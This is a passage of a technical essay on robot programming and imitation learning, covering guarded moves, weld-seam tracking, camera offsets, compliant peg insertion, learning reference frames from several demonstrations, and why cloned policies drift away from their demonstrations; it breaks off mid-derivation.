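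Engineers could define a frame with the robot itself. Lining up the gripper with a part's axes by eye was not very accurate, so several systems had the programmer indicate the origin and a point on each of two axes. The programmer still had to know which object to choose. Later methods infer the frame from several demonstrations. Researchers also use the equation to turn one demonstration into training data for many object positions.

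### Advancing until contact

The simplest way for a robot to find a part is to move toward it until the robot touches something, which engineers call a guarded move. This technique is as old as the industrial robot. In 1960 and 1961, researchers at MIT built their first robot language, MHI, around commands to move in some direction until a sensor reading met a condition. Their robot had touch sensors on its hand.

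By 1983, ASEA, Cincinnati Milacron and IBM offered guarded moves on robots that people taught by guiding. Lozano-Perez works through a program for an ASEA robot that takes parts of different heights from a pallet, carries them to a drilling machine and sets them down on a second pallet. The programmer teaches a position P1 above the tallest part, a position P2 directly below it at the height of the shortest part, and a grasping position P3 below P2. The pickup then has four steps:

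1. The robot moves down from P1 toward P2 with its fingers closed until they touch something.
2. It opens the fingers. (A complete program would raise the arm slightly first, which Lozano-Perez leaves out for simplicity.)
3. It moves down from the point of contact by the taught distance between P2 and P3.
4. It closes the fingers.

In a hypothetical example, P2 is 100 millimeters above the pallet and P3 is 80. If the fingers touch a part at 140 millimeters, the robot grasps it at 120, keeping the 20-millimeter difference between P2 and P3. The contact supplies only one number in B_new, the height. The programmer can teach the whole sequence with no parts on the pallet.

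The same program has a simple form of branching. The programmer teaches the pickup and the set-down as two halves of one procedure, and the program switches a signal on or off to select between them. The programmer then only has to teach a starting position and call the procedure for each place on the pallets.

The robot can detect that its fingers have touched something, but not what they touched. If a 5-millimeter metal chip lies on top of a part, the robot grasps 5 millimeters too high. The search corrects only the height, so the pallet must hold the parts in place horizontally. If a part has slid aside, the fingers may catch its edge or miss it.

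More touches can determine more of the pose. Ahmad (1987), in *Sensors*, describes a robot whose gripper had an infrared beam between its fingers. The robot moved in one direction until an object broke the beam, which located one face, and then in a second direction to locate another. This worked if the object was narrower than the open gripper and had a known height. A robot could also touch the edges of a crooked pallet and calculate the pallet's pose, but Lozano-Perez notes that this required a full programming language because the guiding systems could not do general calculations.

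### Finding a seam and following it

A welding robot can use its own wire as a probe. *Pros and Cons of Robotic Seam Finding and Seam Tracking* (Leath, 2022), a guide from the robot maker Yaskawa Motoman, describes how the power supply puts a low voltage on the wire while the robot moves slowly toward the part, and contact closes the circuit. The robot usually finds two or more known points this way, then shifts the whole program path.

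On a flat table, two touches along one edge give the part's angle and its distance from the robot, and a third touch on an adjoining edge gives its position along the first edge. A small error in the angle causes a larger error in the path farther from the first touch. If the first two touches are 200 millimeters apart and the second lands on a 1-millimeter drop of spatter, the path will be 3 millimeters off at a point 600 millimeters from the first touch.

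Touch sensing is cheap and needs no extra hardware on the robot, but according to Leath it is slower than a laser, gives little information about gaps, and needs material more than 3 millimeters thick to find a lap joint, where one plate overlaps another. It also cannot find a square butt joint, where two plates meet edge to edge, because there is no step for the wire to touch.

Touch sensing happens before the weld, so it cannot correct for metal that bends during welding. For parts with both systematic position errors and random deviations along the joint, Prinz and Gunnarsson suggest correcting the first with a touch sensor and the second with a seam tracker.

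In 1984, the most common seam tracker without a probe used the welding arc as its sensor. The average current or voltage of the arc depends on the distance between the wire and the metal. The robot weaves the torch from side to side across a groove, and this distance shrinks as the torch approaches either wall. If the readings at the two ends of the weave differ, the torch has drifted toward one wall, and the controller shifts the path to reduce the difference. The controller uses a reading at the center of the weave to adjust the torch's height. Present-day equipment works in much the same way. Hirebotics' *Through Arc Seam Tracking (TAST)* describes a system that samples current at the left and right peaks of the weave and voltage at its center.

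A through-arc tracker shifts the taught path toward the groove during the weld without calculating the part's pose, and it depends on the groove having two walls. *Evaluation of an Automatic Seam Tracking/Adaptive Control Welding System for Shipyard Applications* (Fichtelberg, 1985) describes the safeguards in a machine that the Electric Boat shipyard tested. Before welding, the machine touched the walls and bottom of the groove to find its center. During the first four weaves, it only collected reference readings. After that, it could move either edge of the weave by 0.020 inches (0.5 millimeters) at a time. It stopped correcting a side after two successive corrections there, because otherwise it might keep widening the weave in search of a wall "that may not exist".

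The machine also needed a wall at least 0.100 inches high, so it stopped tracking a side once weld metal had filled the groove and left that side's wall too low. Fichtelberg judged the method viable but thought the machine's hardware and software needed more development.

Through-arc tracking doesn't work on sheet metal, where the joint is too shallow. It also cannot find the start of the weld, because there is no signal until the arc is burning. Leath therefore pairs it with a search for the start beforehand.

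Even a working tracker can conflict with the taught program. In *Seam Tracking*, a discussion on ABB's robotics forum, a user describes a robot that followed a seam correctly for 75 millimeters, jumped about 5 millimeters to the left, and then gradually returned. The user had taught a point there only to change the torch angle, but the robot also moved to the point's stored position. Either the program had no way to mark that only the angle mattered, or the user had not found it.

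### Trackers that follow the wrong edge

Laser trackers locate the seam before the torch reaches it. They project a stripe of light across the joint, and an angled camera records how the stripe bends where the surface rises or falls. The controller calculates the joint's position from the shape of the stripe. Laser trackers can follow seams in sheet too thin for a through-arc tracker. They are also useful for laser welding, where the allowable error can be as small as 0.2 millimeters, according to Boldrin (2024).

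Because the sensor measures the seam ahead of the torch, the controller needs the exact pose of one relative to the other. If a knock moves the sensor sideways by a millimeter, every weld will be a millimeter off, even though the tracker still finds every seam. Prinz and Gunnarsson thought such misalignment was so likely in a factory that they expected automatic calibration to become mandatory.

Xiris, which sells cameras for human operators who watch the weld, warns that a laser tracker can also follow deep scratches in the metal as if they were part of the seam, so that the torch runs off the real one. The company has a commercial interest in this claim, but the mechanism is simple. A tracker that looks for a sharp dip in the laser stripe will find one at a scratch.

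Neural networks have not removed the problem. Park, Voeurn and colleagues (2026), in *Enhanced Seam Segmentation for Automated Welding Robot in Construction Through Transfer Learning*, trained networks to mark the pixels of a camera image that belong to the seam. Reflections on metal plates create false edges that look like seams and can make the robot's path unstable. In the worst cases, the marked pixels did not overlap with the real seam at all. Additional training recovered 96 percent of these failures and raised the average overlap (the area shared by the marked and real seams, divided by the total area they cover together) from 59 to 82 percent. In robot tests, the path was on average 2.47 millimeters from the center of the joint, almost ten times closer than with the team's previous system, but still about four times the tolerance for a 0.045-inch welding wire.

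When the tracker follows a scratch, the sensor has failed to identify the object that the engineer correctly chose for it to track. This differs from causal confusion, although in both cases an irrelevant feature steers the robot. The engineer can look for the fault in one measurement, whereas a cloned policy has no such single measurement to check. The engineer can also limit the damage by capping each correction, as the designers of the shipyard machine did.

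A tracker may also lose the seam. Prinz and Gunnarsson point out that somebody then has to program a recovery, which differs between applications and may require a person's help. According to Kah and colleagues, most industrial robots in 2015 accepted sensor corrections only about 20 times a second, which made their responses sluggish and sometimes unstable.

### Offsets from a camera

For picking up and assembling parts, a camera can measure the whole pose at once. Commercial vision systems of the early 1980s calculated the center of a part's outline and the direction of its long axis, if no two parts touched. The camera measures the pose in its own frame, so the controller also needs the camera's pose relative to the robot.

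Current practice still starts with a taught motion. FANUC America's *iRVision Frame Offset and Found Position* (2024), a robot maker's training page, describes how the programmer teaches the handling positions with the part in a reference position. In production, the camera finds each new part and the controller applies an offset to the taught points. The offset corresponds to B_new · inverse(B_taught), the part of the equation that is the same for every taught point.

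The x and y values in an offset can differ greatly from the distance the part moved. In the example with the 10-degree turn, the part's origin moved by 10 millimeters in x and −5 in y, but the offset is about 52 in x and −89 in y. This is because the offset rotates everything about the robot's origin, half a meter away, and its x and y values must also undo the displacement that rotation causes. A technician who expected the values to match the part's movement could easily suspect a fault.

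Programmers need to be careful when re-teaching a single point, because the same offset moves every point on the workpiece. FANUC America's *iRVision Subtract Offsets (when to answer yes or no)* (2024) explains that the controller can remove the current offset before it stores the point. Suppose a programmer corrects the first point of the example while the part is shifted. If the controller stored (539.5, 200.2) without removing the offset, the robot would miss by about 10 millimeters when the next part arrived in the reference position.

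A camera that works in two dimensions also relies on assumptions about the third. FANUC America's *iRVision Part Z Height & Offset Frame* (2026) tells users to define the plane in which the part moves and to enter the part's height. Suppose a camera hangs 1,000 millimeters above a table and a part is 20 millimeters taller than the height entered. A feature 200 millimeters to the side of the camera's axis will appear about 4 millimeters farther from the axis than it is, even if the image is sharp and the software identifies the right feature.

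Saez, in *Robotic Assembly*, a presentation on manufacturing, distinguishes this use of a camera from direct pose programming, in which engineers specify the relationship between the parts from the product's requirements instead of teaching it. The direct method avoids demonstration errors but loses some of the error cancellation that a taught point provides. Saez also lists general camera problems, including reflections, poor contrast and changes in room lighting. Heat also expands the robot's arm, which affects both the vision system's accuracy and the positions the arm reaches.

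In *A sensor enabled robotic strategy for automated Defect-Free Multi-Pass High-Integrity welding* (Loukas, Warner and colleagues, 2022), the operator set the coordinate frame by placing a printed QR code beside each joint, with one edge parallel to the weld. A camera on the robot's arm located the code, so the software didn't need a drawing of the part or have to pick out the joint among clamps and fixtures. The codes also specified the order of the welds. Because a person cannot place a code perfectly straight, the robot used it only to get close, then felt for the groove with the torch and measured the middle of the seam near both ends with a laser. It calculated the weld's true direction from these two points. The resulting paths had an average error of 0.12 millimeters and 0.4 degrees.

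### Letting contact correct the last error

A camera cannot guide a peg into a hole if its error is larger than the clearance. The parts themselves can then provide the correction, because the hole pushes back on a misaligned peg. Lozano-Perez describes a way to use this force, in which the controller makes the arm behave like a spring:

f = K · Δ

Δ is the arm's deviation from its planned path in three directions and three rotations, f contains the corresponding forces and torques, and K is a matrix of stiffnesses. The engineer makes K low for sideways movement and tilting, and high for movement along the peg and twisting about it. The arm then yields when the hole pushes the peg sideways but keeps moving the peg downward. The engineer must again choose a frame, here at the center of the peg's lower end.

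Whitney (2004), in *Rigid Part Mating*, concludes that no robot arm with a practical reach can make fine corrections fast enough as a peg slides down a chamfer, the beveled rim of a hole, because the arm has too much mass. Whitney calculates that with an error of 0.05 inches and a speed of 10 inches per second, the peg has to follow a sideways motion with a basic frequency of 10 cycles per second, and that following its sharper changes requires about 50. A small, light device at the end of the arm can make corrections that fast.

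The device is the remote center compliance, a flexible mount between the wrist and the gripper. Watson (1978) patented a version for the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory in *Remote center compliance system*. In *Peg hole disassembly using active compliance*, Zhang et al. (2019) trace its development to Simunovic and Whitney's analysis of the forces in peg-and-hole assembly.

An ordinary flexible mount bends near the wrist, so a sideways push at the tip of the peg tilts the peg and can make it bind in the hole. The remote center compliance, a device that contains no sensor and needs no program, has its center of bending at the tip instead. A sideways push there moves the peg without tilting it, and a torque turns it without moving the tip sideways. In Whitney's measurements with the center at the tip, almost no insertion force remained after the peg had crossed the chamfer.

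The earlier steps must still bring the peg within reach of the chamfer. Otherwise, the peg lands on the flat surface and nothing pushes it toward the hole. Too much tilt can also wedge the peg, so that friction holds it however hard the robot pushes. Wedging becomes possible when the peg touches both sides of the hole at an angle greater than c/μ, where c is the clearance divided by the hole's diameter and μ is the coefficient of friction. For a 20-millimeter hole with 0.02 millimeters of clearance and a friction coefficient of 0.2, the limit is 0.005 radians, or about 0.3 degrees.

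The device is also designed for a part of a particular length. With a longer peg, the tip lies beyond the center of bending, so a sideways push tilts the peg again. Li, in *Integration of Active Control and Passive Compliance for Peg-And-Hole Assembly*, studies a similar failure, in which a large vision error makes the robot grip the peg at an angle. This puts the center in the wrong place relative to the peg, and Li proposes using force and torque readings to correct the problem.

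### Branches and error checks

Frames and compliance correct errors in position, but a dropped pin requires a different action, which robot languages let programmers specify. One program in WAVE, a language that Stanford researchers developed between 1970 and 1975, puts a pin into a hole. The robot closes its fingers where the pin should be. If they close too far to be holding a pin, the robot opens them, moves down an inch and tries again. If every attempt fails, it prints "NO PIN" and waits for an operator.

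The program then uses a guarded move to check for the hole. The robot holds the pin above the hole's expected position and tries to move down one inch. If a force stops it, the pin has hit the surface, and the robot waits for help. Otherwise, the pin has entered the hole, and the robot pushes it in while yielding to sideways forces.

AL, another Stanford language, let the program keep track of what the robot was holding. After a successful grasp, the programmer could attach the peg's frame to the arm's and then write a command to move the peg to the top of the hole. The system worked out where the arm had to go. Industrial languages were more limited. VAL, which came with Unimation's robots, could define positions relative to arbitrary frames and branch on yes-or-no signals, but in 1983 it could not do general arithmetic on positions.

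Ahmad's laboratory class at Purdue University combined most of these methods to assemble an oil pump from a casing, two gears, a lid and four bolts. The robot used a camera to look for a gear on a light table, then lowered its gripper to the gear with a guarded move. The short gear had to go in first, so the robot lowered each gear onto a surface of known height to tell which one it was holding. If it was the long one, the robot set it aside. If a gear missed its hole, the robot searched in a spiral, in steps smaller than the hole's diameter. If the gears didn't mesh, it turned one of them a little and tried again.

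To pick up the lid, the software built a frame from two holes, then used a slot's position to choose between the two orientations the holes allowed. Ahmad writes that people find the pump easy to assemble, but a robot replaying fixed motions cannot do it reliably. With sensors, the parts did not need to arrive in precise positions, although a fixture still held the casing.

Each check worked only where the programmer had put it, so if a bolt fell after the last check, the pump would be finished without it. Ahmad stresses that a force sensor gives no useful information about a part until the tool touches something, and that a camera is no use when the arm blocks its view. Programmers had no general theory for planning an assembly so that it was guaranteed to succeed, and had to work out by hand what the sensors should read at every stage.

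## Can several demonstrations show a robot what matters in a task?

A coordinate frame lets a taught motion follow a part, but an engineer has to choose which part. Starting in the 1980s, researchers tried to infer such choices from the demonstrations. A single recording isn't enough because it doesn't show what the person would have done in a different scene. If the person repeats the task several times, the differences between the recordings provide some evidence of this.

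### Programs inferred from examples

In 1984 Dufay and Latombe proposed a method in which a robot carried out a task several times in a training phase, and an induction phase then combined the runs into a general plan. *Programming Robots by Example* (1992) presents ETAR, a system for people who cannot program. The user leads the robot through the task, and the software infers a procedure that may contain loops, branches and variables. For example, if the user unloads three parts from a tray, the software would ideally produce a loop that unloads any number of them.

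*Robot Programming by Demonstration* (Billard, Calinon and colleagues, 2008) describes the usual approach of the 1980s. Software cut each recording into subgoals and simple movements, then labeled them with symbols such as "close-to" and "in contact". It turned these into if-then rules and merged several demonstrations into one graph of states and actions. However, a programmer had to define the symbols in advance. If "close-to" meant within 20 millimeters, the system could not learn from any number of demonstrations that a job required the parts to be within 2 millimeters.

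### Variation between demonstrations

Delson (1994) worked directly with the measured paths in *Robot Programming by Human Demonstration*, an MIT thesis supervised by Harry West. A person moves a part around fixed obstacles several times, passing each obstacle on the same side. On a flat surface, the region between the paths must then be free of obstacles, so the robot can take any route inside it. The job needs little accuracy where the paths spread out, and the method relies on the assumption that it needs more where they run close together.

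In one experiment, a person demonstrated a path ten times. The average length was 547 millimeters and the shortest was 507. The software found a path of 449 millimeters that kept a 2.5-millimeter buffer from the edge of the region, and the robot followed it without touching an obstacle. Playing back any one demonstration would have repeated all its wiggles.

The paths may also run close together because of the person's habits. If the person always crosses an open space along the same line, the software will treat that line as a requirement. In this experiment, the mistake would only make the robot's path longer than necessary.

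Variation is harder to interpret when the workpiece moves. In a second experiment, the person slid a ball along the surfaces of a workpiece that shifted by up to 40 millimeters and turned by up to 6 degrees between demonstrations. Some differences between the paths were now adjustments to the workpiece's movement, which the robot also had to learn to make. Delson blindfolded the demonstrator so that they could react only to forces and positions, which the teaching gripper also measured. The software treated any change that matched a detectable misalignment as an adjustment and any other change as inconsistency. Delson's guarantee of success covers only misalignments no larger than those in the demonstrations.

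A signal that appears in every demonstration can still be the wrong one to follow. When the ball reaches a wall, the force toward the wall rises. The person notices and starts to slide the ball along it, so a fraction of a second later the force along the wall rises too. Both changes occur in every demonstration, but a robot that waited for the force along the wall before changing direction would wait forever, because only the change of direction produces that force. Delson's software therefore estimated when the person had changed their action and accepted only signals from before that moment.

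### What to imitate

Billard and colleagues use "what to imitate" for the general problem of deciding which features of a demonstration a robot should reproduce. They separate this from "how to imitate", the problem of finding a movement that suits the robot's own body. In their chess example, a person moves a queen forward several times, with the hand starting from different positions. The robot should reproduce the part of the motion that the chess pieces determine and can ignore where the hand started.

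A common approach is to demonstrate the task under slightly different conditions and treat whatever stays the same as essential. The software gives each feature a weight, then looks for the movement with the smallest weighted error. The result depends on what the teacher varied. In some early systems, the teacher could add examples for situations the previous ones had not covered, or the robot could ask about an ambiguous case.

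### Keeping the shape while the goal moves

Dynamic movement primitives, which Saveriano, Abu-Dakka and colleagues (2021), in *Dynamic Movement Primitives in Robotics*, survey, fix the answer in advance: the robot should keep the shape of the motion and reach its goal. They describe a motion as a pull toward the goal plus a learned force that bends the path on the way. For one coordinate y, a common form is

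τ²ÿ = α[β(g − y) − τẏ] + (g − y₀) f(s)

where y₀ is the start, g is the goal and τ sets the duration. The part in square brackets acts like a damped spring that pulls y toward g. The constants α and β set its strength and damping. The function f gives the motion its shape. It depends on s, which falls from 1 toward 0 during the motion, and it fades to zero as s does. To learn f, the software puts the demonstrated positions, velocities and accelerations into the equation and solves for f at each moment, so one demonstration is enough. By the end only the spring is left, so the motion settles at g even if somebody pushed the arm or moved the goal on the way.

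In this form, the whole motion scales in proportion to g − y₀. Suppose a robot picks up a cup at a height of 100 millimeters, lifts it to 160 and sets it down at 110. If the new surface is at 130, the distance from start to goal triples, so the lift triples too and the cup rises to 280. If the new surface is at 90, the motion turns upside down and the cup dips to 40. Later versions scale the shape differently to avoid these distortions.

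PACO-PLUS, a European research project, extended the method to sequences of actions. Its robot learned from a human demonstration to serve water and to pick up and place objects, and it could do both in new situations. To steer the arm around obstacles, the researchers added a term to the equation. But a movement primitive doesn't identify which object supplies the goal, and like a playback recording, it doesn't store the reason for a curve in the path.

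### Weighting frames by their consistency

Task-parameterized Gaussian mixtures use the variation between demonstrations to identify which object matters at each stage of a task. A Gaussian mixture summarizes data as a set of clusters, each with an average position and a covariance, which measures the spread in every direction. Calinon (2015) explains the method in *A Tutorial on Task-Parameterized Movement Learning and Retrieval*. The experimenter lists candidate coordinate frames, such as one on each object, and the software expresses every demonstration in every frame and fits the clusters in all the frames together. If the gripper always approaches a cup from the same side, the cluster for that stage is narrow in the cup's frame and wide in the others.

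In a new scene, each frame j predicts a position mⱼ with covariance Vⱼ, both converted to the robot's coordinates. The software multiplies the Gaussians, which gives

V = (Σⱼ Vⱼ⁻¹)⁻¹ and m = V Σⱼ Vⱼ⁻¹ mⱼ

In one dimension, V is a variance. Suppose one frame predicts 100 millimeters with variance 1 and another predicts 120 with variance 9. Then V = 1/(1 + 1/9) = 0.9 and m = 0.9 × (100 + 120/9) = 102. The estimate is close to the prediction of the more consistent frame. As the robot carries the cup away, the greater weight can shift to the frame at the cup's destination.

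The fused variance is lower than either frame's, even though the two predictions are 20 millimeters apart. It would still be 0.9 if they were a meter apart, because the formula for V doesn't contain the predictions. A low variance therefore doesn't mean that the demonstrations covered the new scene.

The robot can also use the variance to set how firmly it holds a position. Calinon taught a two-armed robot to hold a cup level in one hand and a sugar cube above it in the other. The robot yielded when a person pushed its arms in ways that didn't interfere with either task.

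In a comparison that used four demonstrations, ordinary regression predicted the motion from the object's position and direction. It worked well between the demonstrated situations, but far from them its output approached an average of the demonstrated motions. The task-parameterized models produced suitable paths in all the new situations, though Calinon judged the paths by eye and reports no success rates. These models did better because they have a built-in assumption that the motion moves and turns with the objects, whereas ordinary regression has to learn this from the data.

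### Objects that never move apart

Suppose a jug stands 200 millimeters to the right of the cup in every demonstration, and the two move around the table together. The gripper's final position is then equally consistent relative to both objects. If both variances are 1, each object's frame gets half the weight. If someone then moves the jug 60 millimeters farther to the right, the cup's frame still predicts the cup's position, but the jug's frame predicts a point 60 millimeters to the right of the cup. The robot averages the two and reaches for empty space 30 millimeters to the right of the cup.

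A hundred more demonstrations with the same spacing would not help. But if the spacing had varied with a standard deviation of 50 millimeters, the variance in the jug's frame would be about 2,501 square millimeters, and moving the jug would shift the target by only about 0.02 millimeters. The data can show which object matters only if the teacher moves the objects independently. A cloned policy has the same problem when two cues always occur together.

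Listing more candidate frames makes accidental matches more likely. Calinon notes that an experimenter can list more frames than the task needs, but then needs more demonstrations to rule out the irrelevant ones. In a cluttered room, the number of objects that cameras detect could grow quickly while the number of demonstrations stays small.

Grasping creates a similar problem because a mug in the gripper moves with it. The gripper's position in the mug's frame becomes almost perfectly consistent, so that frame gets nearly all the weight, even though it predicts only that the gripper should stay where it is. *One Hand Watches The Other* (2026) therefore drops an object's frame once the object is linked to the gripper. The system instead stores the gripper's pose at the start of each skill as a fixed frame, which also lets the robot return an object to its original location.

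### Results with few demonstrations

Sun, Kober and colleagues (2023) tested how much variation the method needs in *Learning from Few Demonstrations with Frame-Weighted Motion Generation*. One robot arm had to move a flower from a vase on a table to a vase held by a second arm. After two demonstrations, the standard task-parameterized mixture failed in all 20 new arrangements of the vases. Two examples are too few to estimate how much a motion varies in three dimensions.

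Their own method succeeded in 14 of the 20. It adapts one demonstration to a new scene by shifting each point of the path:

new point = old point + w × (new vase position − old vase position)

Both the points and the positions of the second vase are measured relative to the first vase, and a similar step handles rotation. The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and changes along the path. The software chooses the weights that best turn each demonstration into the other, and these weights came close to 1 near the second vase. The standard mixture succeeded in 7 of 20 attempts when the researchers used this method to generate extra training examples for it.

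This method needs fewer demonstrations, but the second vase's pose relative to the first must change between the two demonstrations. If it stays the same, the difference in parentheses is zero and every value of w fits equally well.

If the demonstrations don't vary enough to show what the robot's movements should be relative to, a person can specify it by choosing the reference frames. In *Learning to Pick at Non-Zero-Velocity from Interactive Demonstrations* (2021), researchers trained a robot with the object and the goal each in one fixed place. They told it to move relative to the object until the pickup and relative to the goal afterward. They then put the object in 20 other places, and four attempts clearly failed. The distance between the object and the goal could change only within limits, because the robot stopped if its confidence was too low when it switched to the policy for moving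 relative to the goal.

Differences in shape matter as well as differences in position. *Task Parameter Extrapolation via Learning Inverse Tasks from Forward Demonstrations* (2026) used six glasses and pairs of demonstrations, one of a task and one of its reverse. For some glasses, the robot received one demonstration of the task and none of the reverse, which it then had to perform. It succeeded in 83.3 percent of attempts overall, compared with 6.5 percent for another network of the same size. Its success rate was 81.5 percent when two glasses lacked a reverse demonstration and 74.1 percent when three did, since the remaining pairs covered fewer shapes. Yet the two networks' motions differed from the human demonstrations by similar averages, 9.57 and 9.99 degrees, which don't show whether the errors occurred where they would make the task fail.

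### Current uses

These methods remain in use alongside large neural networks. *The e-Bike Motor Assembly* (2023) applied task-parameterized models to an industrial assembly job. *VIDP* (2026) combines them with a diffusion policy, a network that generates actions by gradually removing noise from random ones. *VIDP* also uses the variation between demonstrations to set the arm's stiffness. *RE4* (2026) expresses demonstrated actions relative to the object in hand so that the robot can reuse a single demonstration elsewhere.

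Some recent systems use a model trained on other data to identify which objects matter. *Symskill* (2025) gives a vision-language model images from a demonstration and prompts it to name the reference objects, such as the sink where a person puts a cup. Such a model could choose the cup over the jug even if the two had never moved apart, because it draws on knowledge from outside the demonstrations.

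In *Agent Priors-guided Policy Learning* (Jiang, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a language-model agent proposes several assumptions about what each skill depends on, such as the gripper's pose relative to the object, and trains a separate policy on each. On six simulated tasks with two demonstrations, the system succeeded in 89.6 percent of unfamiliar situations, compared with 37.9 percent for a method that used the same kind of assumption for every task.

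The agent could still accept a wrong assumption, because it checks each policy only from starting states in the demonstrations, and policies built on different assumptions may all succeed from those states.

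## Why does a cloned policy drift away from its demonstrations?

A policy that depends on the right object can still fail, because each of its actions changes what it observes next. When a cloned policy makes an error, it computes its next command from an observation that already contains the effect of that error. If the demonstrations included nothing like that observation, the next command may be worse. Researchers call this compounding error. Playback doesn't have this problem, because its commands stay the same. If a part has shifted to one side, a replayed path misses it by the same distance from start to finish. The physical consequences can still accumulate, as when a badly placed box topples the boxes stacked on it.

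### How a small error grows

Suppose an arm should follow a demonstrated path, and the policy adds a new error of 0.01 millimeters at every step. If e(t) is the arm's distance from the path at step t, then

e(t+1) = a·e(t) + 0.01 mm

where a is the factor by which an existing deviation grows or shrinks in one step. Starting from zero, the error after 50 steps is

e(50) = 0.01 · (a⁵⁰ − 1)/(a − 1) mm

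This is about 11.6 millimeters for a = 1.1 and just under 0.1 millimeters for a = 0.9. If a is exactly 1, the errors simply add up to 0.5 millimeters.

More training data might halve the new error added at each step. But if the existing deviation multiplies by a = 1.1 at each step, it doubles about every seven steps, so halving the new error would delay the arm's drift to a given distance from the path by only about seven steps. Lowering a from 1.1 to 0.9 reduces the final error more than a hundredfold.

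The value of a depends on the physical system and the policy. If g is the factor by which a deviation would change without correction, and k is the fraction of the deviation that the policy corrects, then a = g − k. A ball displaced in a bowl rolls back, so g is below 1, while a pole balanced on a fingertip falls further, so g is above 1. For a robot arm, g depends on the kind of command. If each command is a movement relative to the arm's current position, an existing offset persists and g is about 1. If each command is a target position, the motors pull the arm to the target from any position, and g is close to 0. The policy may still output a displaced target because its input shows the arm in a displaced position.

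With g = 1, a policy that corrects a tenth of each deviation has a = 0.9, and one that mistakenly increases each deviation by a tenth has a = 1.1. Both can have a low training loss because a good demonstrator rarely leaves the path, so the data contain few examples of the right correction.

### Recovery images for a self-driving van

ALVINN, an early neural network that learned to drive from a person, ran into this lack of examples. It steered a modified Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University around 1990. Pomerleau's *ALVINN* describes a first version that learned from simulated road images. Making 1,200 of them took about six hours of computer time. A network trained on gently curved roads performed poorly at a sharp bend.

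In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau describes training a network to predict the steering direction from a camera image of 30 by 32 pixels while a person drove the van. Because the driver kept to the middle of the road, the demonstrations would include no examples of how to return from the edge.

Pomerleau made the missing examples in software. The program shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in 0.25-meter steps, so the van appeared up to 1.75 meters out of place. It moved nearby pixels more than distant ones to keep the perspective correct. It also changed the steering direction for each shifted image to bring the van back toward the center. In terms of the recursion, these images taught the network a suitable k.

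They also helped keep the network from forgetting how to take curves, which could happen when a long straight road gave it a stream of nearly identical images. The program therefore kept a varied set of 200 images and replaced 15 at a time, including the ten the network already predicted best. After about five minutes of training at 4 miles per hour, the network could drive at 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, including on stretches of road it had not seen. Individual networks drove for up to half a mile, until the road ended or they reached a difficult intersection.

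The method relied on simple geometry. For a van on a road, a program can calculate both the shifted view and the correct steering. When a cup has slipped halfway out of a gripper, it is much harder to calculate what a camera would see and what the gripper should do.

### Why the cost can grow with the square of the horizon

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved how bad the drift can get in a simplified setting. The task has a horizon of T steps, and each step costs between 0 and 1. Along the demonstrator's own runs, the policy chooses a different action from the demonstrator with probability ε_t at step t, and ε is the average of these probabilities.

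Until its first different action, the policy meets the same situations as the demonstrator. The probability that the first difference occurs at step t is therefore at most ε_t. The proof then assumes the worst, which is that the policy never recovers and pays the full cost of 1 at every remaining step. There are at most T such steps, so

extra cost ≤ Σₜ ε_t · T = T · Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.001, the bound is 2.5 for a 50-step task and 10 for a 100-step task. If a mistake affected only the step where it occurred, the bound would be Tε, or 0.05 and 0.1 for the same tasks.

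The derivation doesn't show that every policy does this badly, but *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites problems in which the cost does grow with T². It also gives a condition for linear growth. If the policy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, and a single mistake adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over afterward, then the extra cost is at most uTε. If the expert can recover within a few steps, u stays small however long the task is. Keeping ε low in those situations usually requires training data from the policy's own runs, which is the idea behind the DAgger method.

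Bagnell (2015) adds in *An Invitation to Imitation* that the horizon T should be understood as the time over which one mistake can have consequences. A robot that starts afresh with every part has a short effective horizon even if it works all day.

Bagnell also describes a driving game in which a simple linear predictor learned to steer from screen images. It left the road three or four times per lap, however many demonstrations it was trained on. Its error on held-out demonstrations was close to its training error, so overfitting was not the cause. The same kind of predictor almost stopped failing once a teacher had labeled the situations its own steering led to. This is good evidence of drift, although researchers dispute whether similar failures in richer scenes come from drift or from causal confusion.

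### When a longer task need not be harder

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025), in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, contrast the quadratic bound with a result by Foster and colleagues (2024) that the length of the task may have no harmful effect if the loss is suitable. That loss is the average of −log π_θ(aᵢ | oᵢ), which is already used for policies that output probabilities. Its sum over a demonstration measures how probable the policy makes the demonstrator's entire sequence of choices.

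A simplified case shows how the limit on a cloned policy's error can be independent of task length. Suppose there are a million candidate policies, one of which matches the demonstrator exactly, and training picks any candidate that reproduces all of 1,000 demonstrations. A policy that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a fraction δ of runs passes this test with probability (1 − δ)¹⁰⁰⁰. With a million candidates, the chance that any policy with δ above 1.9 percent passes is less than 1 percent. If none does, the chosen policy fails the task at most 1.9 percentage points more often than the demonstrator, whether the task has 50 steps or 5,000, because the calculation doesn't depend on the length of a demonstration.

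Ross and Bagnell's bound has two factors of T because it measures errors per step and allows a penalty of 1 at every step after an error. The simplified case measures errors per run and limits the total penalty for the run, so neither factor appears. It also assumes that a candidate policy matches the demonstrator, which Bagnell considers far too strict in general.

Both results require the policy to choose exactly the demonstrator's action most of the time, which is a more serious limitation for robot arms. A policy can do this when the choice is between left and right, but joint angles are continuous. If the demonstrator turns a joint by 20 degrees and the policy turns it by 20.001, the actions differ. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's average error in predicting a continuous action can shrink toward zero as the data grow, even though it never matches the action exactly.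 Then ε = 1 and the quadratic bound is T², which is useless because the cost cannot exceed T.

### Exponential growth with continuous actions

Differences between a cloned policy and its demonstrator may grow during execution, even if they start below some small tolerance. Simchowitz and colleagues construct problems in which the error during execution is at least proportional to 1.05ᴴ times the error on the demonstrations, up to a fixed ceiling, where H is the horizon. For 100 steps, 1.05ᴴ is about 130. The error grows this way even though the demonstrator and the physical system both respond smoothly, and disturbances die out whether the demonstrator is in control or nobody is.

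The difficulty comes from a direction in which the demonstrations never vary. The learner doesn't know which of two physical systems it is controlling, and the demonstrations look the same in both. Let k now be the policy's response to a deviation in the undemonstrated direction. For one choice of the construction's settings, a policy that copies the demonstrator in the demonstrated direction multiplies the deviation at each step by

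1.5 + k in the first system and k − 0.875 in the second

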